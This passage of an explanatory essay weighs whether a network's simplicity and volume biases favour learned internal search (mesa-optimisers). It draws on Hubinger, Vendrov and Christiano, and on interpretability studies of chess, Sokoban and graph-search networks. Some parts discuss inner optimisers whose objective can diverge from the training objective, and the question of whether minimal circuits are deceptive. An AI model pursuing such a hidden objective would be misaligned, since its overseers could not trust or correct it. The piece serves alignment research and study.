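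Volume cost equals the total error of a Bayesian learner whose prior comes from the network's volumes. Marty's measure is nearly the same total, but with gradient descent in place of the Bayesian learner. It would be a practical way to compare the matched 12-bit functions in networks with separate and looped layers, because it needs only ordinary training runs on at most 4,096 examples.

But using gradient descent instead of sampling matters most for functions like these. If the networks learned the repeated step quickly and the differently wired steps slowly, either volume or the training method could explain the difference. If they learned neither, the volumes would remain unknown, because gradient descent can miss a function that the network can represent compactly, as Shaw and colleagues found with parity.

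## What each answer implies for networks that search

A program that plays a game by trying every line of play is short but does a lot of computation, so it can score very differently on description length, circuit size and depth. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) argue that training could produce such programs inside a network. They call a network a mesa-optimiser if it searches through possible plans or outputs for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the network. This worries them because no programmer chooses that objective, and it may differ from the training objective.

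### The argument from simplicity

One of their examples is a maze. A list of every turn through a long maze is a long description, but a general method for finding paths is fairly short. Training that favours short descriptions might therefore produce a network that can solve any maze, even if it trained on only one.

In *What's General-Purpose Search*, Wentworth (2022) frames the argument in terms of volume, reasoning that a compact policy leaves more parameters free to vary. Wentworth adds that search is recursive. A route from Los Angeles to Seattle consists of shorter routes between cities along the way. The same procedure can find each of them, so one general routine can replace many special ones.

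The advantage depends on how many different situations the network has to handle. Hubinger and colleagues use a toy model in which training has a budget of P bits, and each bit halves the set of networks still under consideration. Training spends f(x) bits on finding a network that can do x bits of search, which means picking the best of 2^x options. It spends the rest on tuning the network's direct responses to N situations, each of which needs a different response. The total for each situation is

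(P − f(x)) / N + x.

An extra bit of search is worth having if training has to supply fewer than N bits to get it, where N is the number of situations. If it takes 100 bits, the extra search is worth having for 1,000 situations but not for 10.

### The objection from limited computation

Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, objects that the maze argument ignores limits on computation. The shortest program for a problem is usually some form of search when running time is unlimited. But a network has fixed computation and memory, which Vendrov illustrates as 50 serial steps, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes for intermediate results. Search uses some of these resources, and a collection of rules of thumb might use them better. Vendrov makes an exception for tasks like randomised mazes, which have few regularities for such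 rules to exploit.

Hubinger and colleagues partly agree. They expect a penalty on description length to favour search and a penalty on running time to discourage it, because working out answers during training leaves less to compute at run time. They also speculate that neither the smallest nor the shallowest circuit that solves a problem can be a mesa-optimiser.

Vendrov also doubted the argument from volume. If most parameters were free to vary, it should be possible to shrink a large language model by a factor of 10 to 100, but in 2022 performance fell sharply when models were shrunk by more than about a factor of two. Bushnaq replied, under Wentworth's post, that a network with half of its directions free would already have a very large volume. A free direction may also involve many parameters at once, in which case nobody can simply delete any of them.

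Part of the disagreement is about what counts as search. Vendrov means procedures that evaluate many candidates. Wentworth includes any general method that takes a problem and returns a plan, such as finding a free slot in one's calendar and then choosing a shop near where one will be then. That class is too broad to have a definite complexity under any measure, though particular procedures within it do.

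### A game tree and a chain of improvements

Suppose a game allows 3 moves per turn and a program looks 6 turns ahead. There are 3^6 = 729 possible sequences of moves and 1,093 positions in total, counting from the current position to the final ones. The program plays out every sequence and scores the 729 final positions with an evaluator. It then works backwards, choosing the best of the three moves for whichever player's turn it is. This takes a few lines of code plus the evaluator, and looking further ahead hardly lengthens the code.

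To compare the measures, suppose that the evaluator takes 1,000 gates in 20 layers, making a move takes 100 gates in 5 layers, and choosing the best of three takes 50 gates in 10 layers. A circuit with separate parts for every position needs 729 evaluators, 1,092 copies of the move rule and 364 comparisons, for a total of 856,400 gates. But the evaluators can all work at once, so the serial depth is six rounds of moves, one evaluation and six rounds of comparisons, which is 110 layers.

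Another program starts with a rough plan and tries to improve it in 1,000 steps. In each step, it changes the plan, evaluates the result and keeps the better version. With parts of the same sizes, one step takes 1,150 gates in 35 layers. Each step needs the plan from the step before, so the steps can't run in parallel unless there is a shortcut.

| Measure | All 729 lines of play | 1,000 successive improvements |
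|---|---|---|
| Description length | the evaluator and a few lines | the evaluator and a few lines |
| Circuit size | 856,400 gates | 1,150,000 gates |
| Serial depth | 110 layers | 35,000 layers |
| Runtime, at one gate per step | about 856,000 steps | 1,150,000 steps |
| Levin's measure | program length plus about 20 bits | program length plus about 20 bits |
| Sensitivity and Lempel-Ziv complexity | depend mostly on the evaluator | depend mostly on the evaluator |

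A penalty on circuit size would count heavily against both programs, but their serial depths differ by a factor of more than 300. If volume follows circuit size, the disadvantage of exhaustive search grows quickly as it looks further ahead, because a seventh turn would triple the number of evaluators. The extra turn would add only 15 layers, so a preference for shallow circuits would hardly affect exhaustive search, but it would count heavily against the chain of improvements. Search therefore needs a long serial computation only when it uses the result of one attempt to choose the next.

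Many practical methods fall in between. A chess program can skip lines that earlier results have ruled out, and with the best possible ordering of moves it has to evaluate only 53 of the 729 final positions. But some evaluations then have to wait for others, so the program does less total work but needs more serial steps.

Jacot's upper limit on the weight norm uses a gate count that also penalises depth. If the gates of each part are spread evenly over its layers, this count is about 5 million for the game tree and 196 million for the chain of improvements. The depth penalty may be an artifact, though, so the difference between the two counts may not mean much.

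### When the smallest circuit would search

Whether the smallest circuit for a task searches depends on the alternatives. If describing a position takes 40 bits, a table of the best moves needs roughly 55 billion gates, far more than a search of a few turns. But each extra turn triples the size of the search, so the table is smaller from about 17 turns on. The table is also shallower, at a little over 40 layers, so the shallowest circuit probably wouldn't search if there were no limit on size. A good set of rules of thumb might be smaller than either, and nobody knows how to rule that out for a game like chess.

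Christiano (2018), in *Open question: are minimal circuits daemon-free?*, gives one reason it is hard to prove that the smallest circuits contain no unwanted optimiser. A natural proof would take a circuit that contains one and turn it into a smaller circuit that still solves the problem. If the optimiser is obfuscated, no efficient procedure can do that.

*Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (Hubinger, 2019) argues that the smallest circuit might well search if the task is varied enough. For a task like "classify this image according to these training examples", the most efficient method may be to run a learning algorithm, which searches for a good model. A table of answers is smaller when there are few such tasks, but it grows with every new one, while the learning algorithm stays the same size.

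One commenter replied that the circuit could contain the results of the search directly, or a mixture of good heuristics. Another pointed out that Hubinger's formal proof never assumes that the circuit searches. The proof shows that if the smallest circuit for a set of tasks behaves badly on one of them, there is a single combined task whose smallest circuit behaves badly, but it doesn't show that small circuits search.

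### What sharing weights changes

With shared weights, only the gates that need parameters of their own add to the volume cost. The next table counts them.

| Weight sharing | All 729 lines of play | 1,000 successive improvements |
|---|---|---|
| None | 856,400 | 1,150,000 |
| Across positions, with separate layers | 1,900 | 1,150,000 |
| Across layers, in a looped network | about 1,150, plus bookkeeping | about 1,150, plus bookkeeping |

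Sharing weights across positions, as a transformer does, removes nearly all of the penalty on exhaustive search. The network then needs one evaluator, six copies of the move rule and six of the comparison, provided it has 729 places to hold the final positions. Sharing weights this way doesn't help the chain of improvements, because its copies come one after another.

Looping helps both, as it did for the step repeated 50 times. A looped network can also avoid using the 729 places by visiting one position at a time and storing the current line and the best results so far. That takes more than 1,000 passes, so exhaustive search by looping needs few parameters but is slow.

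Writing out intermediate reasoning has much the same effect as looping. A language model could write out a plan, then repeatedly write an improved version. If each version takes 10 symbols, 1,000 improvements take 10,000 symbols, but the weights only have to implement the improvement step once.

These savings matter a lot in the toy model. A bit in the model is the same as a bit of volume cost, because each halves the remaining parameter settings, so f(x) is roughly the volume cost of a network that searches 2^x options. Suppose each gate with its own parameters takes 100 bits. With separate parts, going from 512 options to 1,024 takes 512 more evaluators, or about 51 million bits, and is worthwhile only if the network faces more than 51 million different situations. A looped network that already has a search routine may need only a few more bits for a larger counter.

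Hubinger and colleagues also expected recurrent networks to be more prone to search, because they can store intermediate results and have more time to compute. Vendrov accepted that the recursive structure of search makes search more likely in recurrent networks, but not in ordinary transformers.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Researchers have found search-like computation inside several trained networks, which is evidence that networks can represent and learn it. Because gradient descent produced those networks and none of the studies estimates volume, the findings don't show whether a random draw of parameters would favour such computation.

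Leela Chess Zero, the strongest neural chess engine, normally combines a network with a hand-written tree search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search. The network is a 15-layer transformer that uses the same weights for each of the 64 squares. In positions with a single best line, a simple probe could predict the best move two turns ahead from the network's internal values with 92% accuracy. Changing the values stored at the squares of future moves had an unusually large effect on the move the network chose.

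Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line, though this varies a lot with the position. So some look-ahead fits into 15 layers without looping. With only 64 places, the network can't give each of 729 lines its own place, and it probably looks at a few promising ones.

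Leela's network is weak evidence that simplicity leads to search, because it is trained to imitate the results of a search. Its training target is the share of visits that the hand-written tree search gives to each move.

In this network, rules of thumb also sometimes override look-ahead. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, collected 8,648 puzzles in which some middle layer had the right solution but the final output was wrong. The look-ahead worked much as it does in puzzles that the network solves, but the late layers were increasingly biased toward safe moves. When Sandmann and colleagues steered the network away from that bias, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

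### Planning in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, and a wrong push can make the level impossible to finish. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that learned the game from rewards, with no built-in model of how moves change the board. Its network has three recurrent layers and runs them three times per move, using the same weights at every square and on every run.

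Simple classifiers could read the agent's planned routes from its internal values. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time, and they improved when the agent had to stand still for five turns before acting. Bush and colleagues then edited the internal values to make the agent take the longer of two routes. This worked in 90% to 99% of the levels that tested the agent's own path, compared with at most 34% for random edits. It worked in 56% to 81% of the levels that tested the path of a box, depending on the layer.

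*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) traces much of a similar agent's planning to small sets of weights that extend a planned path a square or so at a time. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which the same weights carry back along the path, erasing it so that another can replace it. The agent trained only on 10 × 10 boards, but it could solve a 40 × 40 level after Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied these weights by 1.4.

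Taufeeque and colleagues consider the agent a mesa-optimiser. Its objective differs slightly from the training objective, because the training reward falls with every move but the values attached to a plan don't reflect its length.

This is the closest match to the argument that sharing lets a network search with fewer parameters. Without sharing, a network would need 300 copies of each rule for a 10 × 10 board and three runs per move. But looping may not be necessary. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in an agent with an ordinary residual network, which has separate layers but still shares weights across squares.

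### Transformers trained to search graphs

Saparov, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, trained small transformers to name the next point on a path from a starting point to a goal in a given graph. Networks trained on ordinary random graphs, where the goal was usually only one or two steps away, did badly on longer searches. When the training graphs covered all distances equally and offered no useful shortcuts, a six-layer network learned to search almost perfectly.

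For every point of the graph, this network keeps a set of the points reachable from there, and each layer joins these sets together. The distance it can search therefore grows exponentially with the number of layers, as in Merrill and Sabharwal's construction for connectivity. The network searches many paths at once, so its search is wide and shallow, like the parallel version of the game tree.

Saparov and colleagues found that networks had more trouble learning to search larger graphs, and that adding parameters didn't help. They then let the networks write out intermediate steps, so that a fixed number of layers is enough for any graph. That made the task easier, but the networks still struggled with larger graphs.

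A network can also answer questions about paths correctly without searching. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) reports that transformers learned almost perfectly which points of a grid are connected, but failed to generalise on graphs made of separate chains. It suggests that a network can place the points of a grid in a low-dimensional space and infer from their positions whether they are connected.

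In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) explain when training leads a simplified transformer to search. They prove that L layers are enough to decide whether two points are connected if no shortest path is longer than 3^L steps, and that L layers with non-negative weights cannot handle longer paths. Yet ordinary two-layer transformers trained on random graphs of 20 points failed on nearly every graph made of two 10-point chains, even though the longest path in these graphs, 9 steps, is within the two-layer limit of 3².

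The cause was training graphs with paths longer than 3^L steps, the limit of the search. Searching only that far gives wrong answers on those graphs, so training strengthens a rule of thumb that treats two points as connected if both have many links. When Ye and colleagues left those graphs out, both the simplified and the ordinary transformers learned the search algorithm.

In these experiments, whether a network learned search or the rule of thumb depended on which fit the training data better. To test the effect of volume, both would have to fit the training data equally well. One could then compare networks with separate and looped layers on new graphs where search and the rule of thumb give different answers, though a difference between the networks could still come from gradient descent rather than volume.
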